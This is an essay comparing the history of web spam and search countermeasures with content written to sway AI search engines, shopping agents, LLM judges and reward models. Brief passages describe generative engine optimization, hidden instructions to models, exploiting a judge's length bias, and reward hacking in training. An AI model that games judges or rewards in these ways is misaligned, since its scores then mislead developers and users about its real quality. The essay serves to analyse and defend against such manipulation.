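# What the history of web spam predicts about content written to influence AI agents and judges

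## Why automatic selection attracts content made to influence it

Web spam is content or links made to give a page a higher search ranking than its value to readers would earn. It is almost as old as search engines. Since about 2023, something similar has developed around large language models, the AI systems that now answer questions, compare products, grade work and produce the scores developers use to train other models. Businesses and authors have begun to write for these systems as well as for people, and sometimes instead of people.

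In both web spam and content written to influence AI agents and judges, a machine selects among items, someone gains when it selects theirs, and that person can change features the selection depends on. Such a feature is a manipulable signal if the person can change it without improving the thing it stands for. Examples are the words in a page's title, which signal its subject, and a product's star rating, which signals its quality. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) reviews a decade of research on the search version of this problem, which computer scientists call adversarial information retrieval. It attributes part of the difficulty to the openness of the web, where anyone can publish anything and truthful signs of quality are therefore mixed with deceptive ones.

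### Who selects, and who supplies the content

A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for a query. Google divides the work into crawling (downloading pages), indexing (analyzing and storing them) and serving (matching stored pages to a query). *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) described ranking as a combination of two scores, relevance and importance. Relevance is usually the similarity between the words of the query and those of the page. Importance is the page's general popularity, which engines often infer from links, as Google's PageRank does. The page's owner supplies the text, and the owners of other sites supply the links. Google doesn't accept payment for a higher place among the ordinary results, so an owner who wants one has to change the signals used to rank the page. This is called search engine optimization (SEO), whether or not the engine's rules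 permit the change.

In an AI search engine, a search engine usually fetches candidate web pages, a second program (a reranker) cuts them to a handful, and a language model writes an answer that cites some of these (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*). Pages outside the handful have no effect on the answer. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization, or GEO, for changing content so that an AI search engine retrieves, cites or recommends it. Site owners again supply this content, but they no longer need a site, because operators can publish on platforms the engines already treat as reliable, as *GEOHunter* (2026) points out in its study of one GEO network.

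A shopping agent is a language model that compares products for a user and recommends or buys one. It may use product data that merchants upload, or it may operate a web browser, where, according to Google, it can work from screenshots and the page's underlying code. Sellers write the listings, and the reviews come from buyers and people pretending to be buyers.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, such as school essays or another model's answers. The author supplies nearly all the information the judge uses. Judges also have known weaknesses. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists a bias toward longer texts, sensitivity to the order of presentation and a preference for the judge's own output. An author can immediately exploit the length bias by writing more.

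When a reward model does the scoring, the content comes from another model in training rather than a person. Developers use the scores as the reward, so training reinforces whatever scores well. If an empty habit of phrasing earns a high score, training reinforces it even though nobody intended to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, and enough of it can make the trained model worse by a better measure.

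### A model with two sellers

Economists have a compact way to describe what the suppliers will do. The version here simplifies the one that Frankel and Kartik (2019) built in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, with search rankings and fake reviews among its applications. A seller has a product of quality q and adds an amount of manipulation m. The selector cannot tell the two apart and measures only their sum, q + m. It gives this signal a weight w in its score, and each unit of score is worth b to the seller. Manipulation costs m²/(2g), so each extra unit costs more than the last, and a larger g means cheaper manipulation. The seller's profit is

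b·w·(q + m) − m²/(2g).

One more unit of m brings in b·w and costs m/g. The seller stops where these are equal, which gives

m = g·b·w.

In this model, how much a seller manipulates doesn't depend on the product's quality, because a given increase in score is worth the same to every seller. Sellers manipulate different amounts because they differ in g, which Frankel and Kartik call gaming ability. For a website, g might reflect the owner's skill at SEO, interest in it or resources.

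Suppose b and w are both 1. Seller A has a better product than Seller B (q = 7 versus 5), but Seller B finds manipulation easier (g = 4 versus 1).

| Situation | A's signal | B's signal | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither manipulates | 7 | 5 | A |
| b = w = 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | B |
| w or b halved | 7 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | A |
| B's g halved | 7 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | A |

B wins whenever the gap in manipulation, 3·b·w, exceeds the gap in quality, which is 2. So the right order survives as long as b·w stays below two thirds. In the last two rows both sellers still manipulate, but too little to change the order. If A and B had the same g, they would add the same amount and the order would never change. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, likewise find that no information is lost when everyone games equally well. The harm comes from uneven ability, and it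 grows with the stakes. When b is 10, A shows 17 and B shows 45, and the signal mostly measures who is good at manipulating. Frankel and Kartik proved the general result that higher stakes or easier manipulation make the signal reveal more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done anyway.

This is one form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People usually quote the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is too strong for the model above, in which a measure under moderate pressure still ranks the sellers correctly.

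Gao and colleagues found a similarly partial effect when they simulated the process with an AI ranker. One language model ranked documents for 120 queries in six domains. A statistical procedure identified the five features that best distinguished the highly ranked documents, a second model rewrote some of the lower-ranked ones toward those features, and the cycle ran 20 times. In every domain, resemblance to the winning profile became less correlated with quality, as judged by a third model. The correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for web search, and the average drop across domains was 0.07. Rewriting toward randomly chosen features weakened the correlation less in the three domains where they tried it, so the decline seems to come from pursuing rank rather than from rewriting itself. However, the correlations were weak at the start, and average quality held roughly steady in several domains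 and rose in one.

Computer scientists have modelled this problem as a game. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a Contestant sees the rule and can alter, at a cost, what the Jury will see. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant makes any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury moves first and can plan for this. In the paper's example, a school discovers that the number of books in a home predicts a child's success and starts to admit children by that number, so parents fill the attic with unread books.

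If every family would buy up to 40 books to win a place, the school can raise its requirement from 100 books to 140 and admit the same children as before, though some deserving families will have to buy books too. But if some families would buy 10 and others 400, no single cutoff can separate the deserving families from the rest, which is the same problem as with sellers A and B. Planning for the response still helps. On data about review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the classifier that Hardt and colleagues designed for gaming beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had partly misjudged how hard gaming was for them.

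### What the selector can do about it

A defender can change any of the three terms in the formula m = g·b·w, but the quickest to change is usually w, the reliance on the signal. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that search engines came to give little or no weight to meta tags, the descriptive keywords that owners can put in a page's hidden header, after heavy spamming. Google likewise limits the credit a page gets for a domain name that exactly matches a query, such as one containing "best-places-to-eat-lunch". The drawback is that the engine loses some of the information a domain name gives about a site.

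Frankel and Kartik calculated how much weight a selector should give to data that sellers can manipulate. In their main example, a selector that takes the data at face value gives them a weight of 1. If the selector keeps refitting its rule as sellers respond, the weight settles at about 0.68. The best weight is lower, about 0.59. Because 0.68 is already the best fit to the data the selector has, a slightly lower weight adds almost no misjudgment, but it reduces manipulation and so improves the data. By their formula, the average squared error is 0.32 at the settled weight, 0.29 at the best weight, and 1.00 when the data are taken at face value, which is no better than ignoring them. The selector has to commit to the lower weight, though. Once sellers manipulate less, the best fit to the cleaner data is a weight of 0.74, so an engineer who refits the model will want to raise the weight, which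 brings the manipulation back.

Making manipulation harder means lowering g. Spammers pay to register and host their own sites, so a signal that takes a thousand sites to fake is safer than one that takes a line of text. Some features are hard to fake because changing them would defeat the spammer's purpose. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that links to malicious software. The sender could get past a filter by removing the link, but would then have no reason to send the message.

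A defender can also reduce b, the payoff. Google generally shows no more than two listings from the same site among its top results, so a third optimized page on that site earns its owner little. Cutting off the money from a high rank also reduces the payoff, and it can affect spammers whose pages no filter has caught.

The fourth option is detection. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find offending sites, and may lower them in the results or drop them. Suppose the selector detects and disregards manipulation with probability p. The expected gain per unit falls to (1 − p)·b·w, so both sellers manipulate less. In the example, any p above one third keeps A ahead of B when both escape detection. Any p above one half keeps A ahead even when the selector catches A and misses B. Detection therefore need not be very good to be useful, but its mistakes harm honest suppliers. The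 filter that Li and colleagues built for AI search cut the success rate of seven GEO methods from 50% to 6% on average, but it also reduced the use that answers made of honest pages by 6%.

Selectors often keep their rules secret, which makes the rules harder to exploit. Hardt and colleagues do not think secrecy works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results.

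### Where improvement ends and manipulation begins

So far every change a seller makes has counted as manipulation. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their model treats effort as pure gaming, though a student who crams for a test may also learn something. A site owner who rewrites a confusing page may likewise raise both q and the score, and selectors should not want to discourage that.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined spam as any action meant to raise a page's rank without raising its "true value". They acknowledged that some SEO firms help authors produce well-structured pages, but held that most SEO firms spam. Google defines spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems. Its earlier wording mentioned only ranking highly, but on 15 May 2026 the company made explicit that the policies also cover AI-generated answers in its search engine, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Google accepts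 a paid link if the page's code marks it so that it passes on no ranking credit, and otherwise treats it as spam. It considers writing a first-hand review good practice, but prohibits producing a separate page for every way of phrasing a query mainly to influence the results.

Optimization is even harder to distinguish from manipulation in text written for language models. Li and colleagues observe that the features GEO adds, such as statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, are also features of good honest pages, so optimization and manipulation use the same methods and differ in intent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) proposes judging a rewrite by whether it is truthful, keeps the original meaning, is open about what it is and contains no hidden instructions to the model (indirect prompt injection). Li and colleagues train their filter to demote pages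 that their owners have rewritten truthfully and openly, purely to get cited, whereas Martinez's criteria would allow them. Martinez seems right when the rewrite makes a true fact easier to find, since readers benefit too. When it only makes the page sound more authoritative, readers gain nothing and it may displace a better page.

This blur also makes manipulation harder to penalize. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) modelled a platform that penalizes manipulative features. As those features become more closely correlated with quality, the penalty hits more good pages, so the best penalty becomes lighter. Past a certain correlation, the best policy is no penalty. They propose rewarding facts that the platform can check. A rewritten page about earbuds would earn credit for highlighting the eight-hour battery life and the weight of each bud if the original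 page supported both, but none for adding "industry-leading". However, the check compares a page's new version with its old one, so it doesn't work for a page that its owner optimized from the first day, which has no old version.

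## 1994 to 2010: Keyword stuffing, link farms and the first countermeasures

The first popular web search engines, such as WebCrawler and Lycos (both opened in 1994), ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the query. A common scoring method, TF-IDF, multiplies two numbers for each query word on a page. Term frequency (TF) is the word's share of all the words on the page. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that few pages contain, so "apple" counts for more than "the". In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's spam taxonomy, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words (a TF of 0.2) and occurs in 4 of 40 documents (an IDF of 10), so the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the query "apple".

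A page's owner can do little about the IDF, which depends on everyone else's pages, but has full control of the TF. Adding ten more copies of "apple", a practice called keyword stuffing, brings the count to 16 words out of 40 and doubles the score to 4, though readers learn nothing more about apples. Repeating a word helps with only one query, so to match many, spammers dumped long lists of unrelated words into a page, sometimes whole dictionaries. Dumping worked best for rare words, because so few other pages matched them that even a poor page could reach the top results.

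A stuffed page looks absurd to a human visitor, so spammers hid the stuffing. They set white text on a white background, or put links on transparent one-pixel images. Some pages sent the browser to a different page as soon as they loaded, so the engine indexed the stuffed page and the visitor never saw it. Engines could easily spot a redirect in the page's header, so spammers moved it into scripts, which crawlers at the time didn't run.

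Search engines could ignore the keywords in meta tags, but they needed the title and body text, which are often the best evidence of what a page is about. They filtered out plain repetition instead. Spammers responded by inserting their keywords into text copied from elsewhere, which diluted the repetition. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give an example in which "airfare", "plane tickets" and "hotel rooms" interrupt a sentence about tact.

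### PageRank and the link farm

Links seemed harder to fake, because other people write them. PageRank, which Google's founders described in 1998, scores a page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves score well:

p(i) = (1−c)/N + c·Σ p(j)/out(j)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over the pages j that link to page i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. The formula models a surfer who follows a random link from the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. If no page links to it, the surfer reaches it only by jumping, and its score is 0.15/N. The average page scores about 1/N.

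Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) recall in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that researchers originally considered PageRank highly resistant to spam, because a small local change in links has little effect on scores across the web. The weakness is in the term (1−c)/N. Every page receives this baseline score regardless of its links, so a spammer can raise a target page's score by creating many pages that link to it.

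Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how to collect the most from them. The spammer builds a link farm of k pages around one target page. Each farm page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Suppose that nobody outside links to the farm. The target divides its score p equally among the farm pages, so each of them has the score

b = (1−c)/N + c·p/k.

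The target receives the whole of every farm page's contribution:

p = (1−c)/N + c·k·b.

Putting b into the equation for p gives p = (1−c)(1+ck)/N + c²p, and therefore

p = (1+ck)/((1+c)N).

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target scores 46.5/N, about 310 times as much as a page with no incoming links. The farm's 101 pages have a total score of 101/N, the same as 101 average pages, so the farm hasn't created any PageRank. Its links have concentrated nearly half of that total on the page the spammer wants people to find.

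The links back to the farm multiply the target's score by 1/(1−c²), or 3.6, because part of the score that leaves the target returns through the farm pages, then leaves and returns again. Without these links, the target would score only 12.9/N.

Each extra farm page adds 0.46/N to the target's score, however many pages the farm already has, so the only limit is what the pages cost. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, but by 2005 cheap domain registration and hosting had made them very common.

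Spammers could also gain by cooperating. Suppose two of them have 100 farm pages each. If they link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the farm pages, each target's score rises from 46.5/N to 86/N, because the score that used to go back to the farm pages now passes between the targets. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers already used all the structures they analyzed. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 ranked there because of link manipulation.

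Search engines also treated anchor text, the clickable words of a link, as a description of the linked page, so people could manipulate rankings without a link farm. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers around the world got George W. Bush's home page to the top of several engines' results for "miserable failure" by using those words in links to the page.

One defense was to look for the dense linking typical of farms. *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, 2012) describes a method by Baoning Wu and Brian Davison that flags a page if at least three neighbors both link to it and receive links from it. The method then flags any page that links to three or more flagged pages. It would easily catch the farm described above, where all 100 farm pages exchange links with the target. But *Link Spam Alliances* also shows that the target's PageRank is the same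 if it links back to only one farm page, so the spammer can stay below the threshold without losing any PageRank. The method could also flag honest sites on a shared subject, which may link densely to one another because their readers find it useful.

### TrustRank

TrustRank dealt with the weakness in the formula rather than the shape of the farm. Gyöngyi and colleagues kept the PageRank recursion but let the surfer jump only to pages that a person had checked:

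t(i) = (1−c)·d(i) + c·Σ t(j)/out(j)

If people have vetted s pages, d(i) is 1/s for each of them and 0 for every other page. The idea relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so trust passed along links should mostly reach other good pages. Trust weakens with distance from the vetted pages, and a page with many links passes only a little trust along each.

Pages in an isolated farm no longer receive any score just for existing, so each has a score of b = c·t/k, and the target's score is t = c·k·b = c²t. Since c² is less than 1, the only solution is t = 0, however many pages the farm has.

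This changes once a trusted page links to the target. Let λ be the trust that arrives over such links, that is, the sum of t(j)/out(j) for the outside pages. Then t = cλ + c²t, so

t = cλ/(1−c²).

The farm multiplies any trust that gets through by 3.6. The number of farm pages no longer affects the result, so one page exchanging links with the target works as well as a million. TrustRank thus removes the reason to build bigger farms and makes a link from a trusted site essential for spammers.

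Links from reputable sites were already valuable under PageRank. A blog page with 100 times the average score and 20 links passes 5/N through each link, which raises the target's score as much as 33 farm pages would. A spammer who couldn't get that link could build the 33 pages instead. TrustRank removes that option, which makes comments on reputable blogs, pages on hacked sites and paid links more attractive.

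Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on AltaVista's full search index from August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. They wanted seeds from which many other sites were reachable, so they ran PageRank with every link reversed. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories, including their thousands of outgoing links. They discarded sites that no major directory listed, and the first author then examined 1,250 sites and kept 178 as seeds, each with an identifiable authority behind it, such as a government body, a university or a company.

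To measure the result, the same author judged a separate sample of sites. Of the 748 usable sites, 135 were spam. The sample came in equal numbers from 20 groups, each holding 5% of all PageRank, so the top group contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the judged sites in the second group were spam, as were about half in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers regrouped the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell seven groups on average, while reputable sites mostly stayed in place.

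Lower in the ranking, TrustRank was much less useful. Of the judged sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% in the whole sample. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero, whether good or bad. This matters less than it might seem because users rarely look beyond the first results. A more serious limitation is that the spam dated from 2003, before spammers had any reason to design it against TrustRank. The experiment shows that the method could separate existing spam from good sites, but not how well it would work against spammers who knew about it.

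Later work suggests that spammers could get around TrustRank. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour report that Chen and colleagues found many spam pages with plenty of links from good pages. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by penalizing sites whose incoming links grew quickly. Their version caught slightly more spam but missed spam sites whose links stayed stable. Improving the choice of seeds helped more. TrustRank favors subjects that the seed sites cover well, so *Topical TrustRank* (2006) calculated trust separately for each topic. Its best version left up to 43.1% less spam among the top-ranked sites than the original.

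### Comment spam and nofollow

Spammers had several ways to get links from reputable sites. Some built a "honey pot", a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to the spam. Others bought expired domains that other sites still linked to, or got their sites past the editors of web directories. Most of these methods take some money or patience, but commenting on blogs takes neither, and a program can post thousands of comments. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina quote a typical one, which begins "Nice story" and then mentions a trip to a Las Vegas casino, with a link.

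The low cost mattered because each visitor brought in so little money. In 2005, according to figures that Castillo and Davison cite, a spammer could expect to earn about $6 from a sale of Viagra and a few dollars from a sale through Amazon or eBay. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views to make a profit.

Bloggers at first defended themselves, for example by sharing lists of the domains that appeared in spam comments. Sites that let the public post could also require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, or limit how often anyone could post. In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN Search introduced support for the "nofollow" attribute. A site could add it to the code of a link, and the engines would then give the linked page no ranking credit for that link. Blogging software soon added the attribute automatically to every link in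 a comment.

Nofollow's strength is that nobody has to decide whether a comment is spam. A search engine has trouble distinguishing the links a page's owner chose from those a stranger added, but the owner's software can distinguish them. The drawback is that honest commenters also lose credit for good links. The English Wikipedia accepted this drawback in 2007, when it applied nofollow to all its external links.

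Nofollow protected search rankings better than it protected blogs, where comment spam continued. Suppose each link that counts toward rankings is worth one cent to a spammer, and a program can post 1,000 comments for ten cents. If every link counts, the comments bring in $10. If 90% of blogs adopt nofollow, the comments still bring in $1, ten times their cost. The spammer could skip blogs that use nofollow, but checking a blog may cost more than posting to it. Some readers also click the links, which is worth something even if search engines ignore them. Bloggers still had to delete the comments, even when the links had no effect on rankings.

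Nofollow also works only against spam that depends on links. Since 2023, people have planted comments on Reddit to influence AI search engines, and these comments can influence them through text alone.

### Classifiers for machine-made pages

Link farms needed thousands of pages, and spammers used programs to write them. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) proposed using statistics to find these pages. The researchers had been studying how web pages change over time when they came across large numbers of machine-generated pages on a handful of servers in Germany. Such pages differed measurably from the rest of the web, and the researchers found that pages with extreme values on these measures were very likely to be spam.

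*Content evaluation*, their patent application (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), explains some of the measurements. Spammers often invented host names, the part of a web address that identifies the site, by stringing together search terms, which made the names unusually long and full of dashes and digits. One machine might answer to thousands or even millions of these names. A spam page could then appear to recommend independent sites for Belgium, Holland and France when all of them were on the same computer. Dividing the number of sites a page links to by the number of machines hosting them reveals this pattern. However, the application acknowledges that community sites that give every member a personal host name also have many names on one machine, so an extreme value justifies a closer look but does not prove spam.

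Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues examined the text of web pages in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006). They hand-labeled a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million that Microsoft's crawler had collected in August 2004, and found that 2,364 (13.8%) were spam. This figure probably understates the share of spam on the web, because the crawler already discarded or downgraded some of it.

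Several simple measurements helped identify spam. Pages with 24 or more words in the title were more likely to be spam than not. File compression removes repetition, so repetitive pages shrink more, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam. Pages with very long words were also suspicious, because spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to catch people who forgot to type the space.

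No single measurement was good enough, so the researchers trained a decision tree, a kind of flow chart that tests one feature after another. They improved it by boosting, which trains a series of trees, each giving more weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their predictions. They always tested on pages they had kept out of the training.

| Method | Spam caught (of 2,364) | Pages misclassified (of 17,168) |
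|---|---|---|
| Call nothing spam | 0 | 2,364 |
| Compression only, the best single feature | 660 (27.9%) | 2,068 |
| Decision tree with all features | 1,940 (82.1%) | 788 |
| Ten trees with boosting | 2,037 (86.2%) | 526 |

The boosted version missed 327 spam pages and wrongly flagged 199 legitimate ones, or 1.3% of the legitimate total. That is a good result for a laboratory test, but at the same rate a search engine with a billion legitimate pages would wrongly flag 13 million of them. This is a reason to use such a score to lower a page's rank or send it to a reviewer rather than to delete it automatically.

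The features also show how far the two sides had already adapted to each other. A page of words drawn at random from a dictionary is easy to catch because it contains too few common words such as "the" and "of". A spammer can fix that by repeating one common word, but Ntoulas and colleagues foresaw this and also measured how many different common words a page used. A spammer can also draw words at their natural frequencies, which passes the test for common words but produces implausible sequences, so the researchers checked how often each run of three or so words occurred across the whole collection.

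Spammers could get around even that by using real sentences, as the German spam pages did. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes how a program assembled each page from a large collection of well-formed German sentences. Every sentence was plausible by itself, so the researchers searched instead for pages made of phrases that also appeared elsewhere. This method depends on spammers having to copy their sentences from somewhere, which was a safe assumption when no program could write convincing new ones.

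### Planning for a spammer who adapts

Ntoulas and colleagues considered how spammers might respond, but they trained and tested on spam from the same month. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already built spammers' responses into the classifier, using email spam as their test case. They started from the observation that a filter usually works well when new, gets worse as spammers learn to defeat it, and has to be rebuilt by hand.

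"Adversarial Classification" (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Its filter, a naive Bayes classifier, in effect adds up points for the words in a message. Suppose "casino" is worth 3 points, certain harmless words are worth −1 each, and the filter rejects any message above 1. A spammer who knows this can add two of the harmless words to a message containing "casino", which lowers its score to 1 and gets it through. The spammer makes the changes that take the least effort, provided the message is worth that effort, as in the game that Hardt and colleagues described eleven years later.

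The designer can calculate that response in advance. For each innocent-looking message, the improved filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have altered to produce it, and raises the estimated probability of spam accordingly. A message that contains "casino" and exactly two of the harmless words looks suspicious, because a disguised spam message would look the same. In the experiments, this filter did much better against adapting spammers than an ordinary filter did.

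The school that raised its book requirement planned ahead in the same way. In both cases, it is hard to know what the other side can do and how much effort it would take. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the filter's designer knows how much effort each change takes the spammer, and that the spammer knows the filter. A designer who overlooks an easy kind of change, or overestimates the effort it takes, will plan for the wrong response. And once spammers learn that the filter has changed, they can work out a new response.

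### Cloaking and how engines detected it

All these classifiers assess the page that the crawler receives. In cloaking, the spammer's server sends the crawler one page and human visitors another. The crawler might receive an article about cheap flights, for example, while a person who clicks on the search result gets a casino site. The server can recognize a crawler by its network address, if the spammer keeps a list of the addresses that search engines use, or by the user-agent field, which names the visiting software.

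The natural test for cloaking is to request the page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. Marc Najork proposed the simplest version, which counts any difference as cloaking. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour explain that this version raises false alarms on every page that changes often. For example, a news site may well have a new headline by the second request.

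Wu and Davison distinguished cloaking from ordinary changes between visits by fetching four copies of each page, two as a crawler and two as a browser. They counted the words that appeared in both copies of one kind and neither copy of the other. This usually excluded words from a headline that changed between visits, but included a word like "casino" if the site sent it to every browser and no crawler. If the count exceeded a threshold, they classified the page as cloaked. By this test, 3% of one data set and 9% of another were cloaked. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more cloaked pages.

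A consistent difference is not always deceptive, though. Some sites sent crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which made indexing easier, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought some search engines might welcome this. Researchers therefore distinguished syntactic cloaking (any difference) from semantic cloaking (a difference meant to deceive the ranking system). *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) addressed the second kind, which is harder to detect, and noted that few publications had dealt with cloaking compared with content and link spam.

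The comparison also fails if the server recognizes that the supposed browser is a crawler. The engine can easily change the name in the user-agent field, but if the request comes from a network address on the spammer's list of crawler addresses, the server sends the crawler's version every time and the copies match. The engine therefore needs addresses that spammers don't know, and it has to download each page four times instead of once, so the test is better suited to suspicious pages than to the whole web.

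When search engines found deception, they could remove the site. In 2006 Google temporarily removed the German websites of BMW and Ricoh from its index. Castillo and Davison use the case to show that high-quality sites spam too. Removal is a strong deterrent for a company like BMW, which has one well-known address that customers look for, but a spammer with a thousand disposable domains can register another.

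### Which countermeasures lasted

The defenses that held up best either made faking a signal pointless or tested for something the attack required. The simplest was ignoring meta tags, and *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) found that search engines still usually did so. Nofollow lasted for a similar reason, and Google later extended the idea to paid links. Comparing what crawlers and browsers receive remains a sound test for cloaking because cloaking requires sending them different pages.

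Tests for the habits of particular spammers stopped working much sooner. Repetition, reciprocal links and odd word frequencies helped identify spam for a time, but spammers could change them without losing much. Classifiers remained useful as a method because search engines could add features and retrain them. This took continuing human work, and in 2011 Castillo and Davison wrote that search engines' systems still needed people to label examples because spam techniques varied so much.

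Search engines also kept using links to rank pages, but no longer counted them all equally. A link from an established site is harder to get than a page on a new domain, and that difference remained useful even after spammers began buying such links, a practice Google penalized more heavily from 2012. But a site is only as trustworthy as its control over what appears on it. Web directories once had high PageRank because their editors chose what to list, but some editors checked carelessly and let spammers in. By the time of Farooq's survey, search engines gave directories less weight.

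## 2011 to 2014: Ranking penalties and action against spammers' income

The classifiers of the 2000s were good at finding pages that programs had written, but by 2010 people were writing many of the pages that search users complained about. Companies known as content farms paid freelancers small sums for huge numbers of articles on whatever people searched for. The best known was Demand Media, whose site eHow published short how-to articles. Content farm articles were usually original and grammatical, and the sites broke few rules, but readers often learned little from them.

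### Panda and the content farms

Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (February 2011) announced a ranking change later known as Panda. The change lowered the rankings of sites that added little value, copied from other sites or were not very useful, and noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. eWeek described content farms as the main target.

Google's engineers told *Wired* that they first asked outside testers about a sample of sites, including whether they would be comfortable giving a site their credit card number. They then looked for measurable features that predicted the testers' answers. Earlier classifiers had learned from examples of spam in much the same way, but Panda was built to detect low quality, so Google could lower a site's ranking without showing that its owner had cheated.

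Panda also made it risky to add thin articles. Every page added to a link farm raises the target's score, but weak pages in one part of a site could now lower the rankings of the rest. Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) therefore advised owners to improve such pages or remove them.

In April 2011 Google extended Panda to all English-language users and, in some cases, began to consider which sites people had blocked from their results. Google (2011) said these additions affected about 2% of US queries. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that when Panda reached other languages in August, it noticeably changed 6–9% of queries in most of them.

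eHow escaped the first version of Panda but lost traffic after the second. Demand Media removed many of its articles and later moved into selling art online. Its decline suggests that Panda made mass-produced articles a worse business, though one company's history can't show how much income the industry lost as a whole.

### Paid links and Penguin

Panda dealt with a site's content, but a site could also rank highly because of links its owner had paid for. For months, including the Christmas season of 2010, the American department store J.C. Penney appeared at or near the top of Google's results for searches as varied as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". In February 2011 the *New York Times* attributed these rankings to links on about 2,000 pages, which an SEO specialist working with the newspaper had found. Many of the pages were on sites unrelated to what Penney sold. Penney said it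 had not known about the links.

Google lowered Penney's rankings within hours of confirming the scheme. At 7 p.m. one Wednesday, Penney ranked first for "living room furniture", and by 9 p.m. it ranked 68th, according to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011). Penney fired its search consultants. The *Times* also reported that Google had caught the company breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010, but had not checked whether it had stopped. A large scheme by a famous company could therefore run through the most profitable weeks of the year, even after Google had caught that company breaking its rules.

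The scheme may well have been profitable. The Drum cites a study in which the first result received 34% of Google's traffic, about twice as much as the second. Penney regained its rankings after about three months, and by then it had already made its Christmas sales.

In April 2012 Google introduced an automatic penalty, later known as Penguin. Google (2012) said it would lower the ranking of sites that broke its existing spam rules, but did not reveal which signals it used. The penalty seems to have mainly affected sites with too many low-quality incoming links, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012). SISTRIX's *Google Penguin Update* gives Google's figures for the launch, which affected 3.1% of English queries, about 3% of German, Chinese and Arabic ones, and 5% of Polish ones, because Polish results contained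 more spam. The October 2012 update affected only 0.3% of English queries. *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013) reports that a new version in May 2013 affected 2.3% of English queries in the US.

These percentages measure how often users might notice a difference. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, said that replacing one tenth-place result with another might not count, but a change in the top five more likely would. The percentages don't measure how much spam Google removed or how much money spammers lost.

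Some link sellers went out of business. Build My Rank, which sold links from its own network of blogs, closed in March 2012 after Google removed most of the blogs from its index. Others continued, and there are no good figures on how much the trade shrank overall.

### Sabotage with bad links

Penalizing a site for bought links can deter its owner from buying them when ignoring the links would not. Suppose a bought link costs $2 and earns the site $10 if the search engine counts it, and the engine detects 70% of bought links. If the engine only ignores the links it detects, the average link brings in $3, for a profit of $1, and the owner keeps buying. If each detected link also costs the site $5 in lost business, the owner loses an average of $2.50 per link and has a reason to stop. But because anyone can link to any site, someone could also buy links to a competitor's site to get it penalized.

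But a competitor can now sabotage the site by buying links to it, choosing the crudest available because the engine is almost certain to recognize them. Each link costs the competitor $2 and the site $5, so the sabotage is profitable if the competitor gains more than $2 of the business the site loses. If the engine ignores the links instead of penalizing the site, the competitor spends $2 per link and gains nothing.

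It is hard to know how common such sabotage was. A site owner whom Google has caught buying links has an incentive to blame a rival, and the links look the same whoever bought them.

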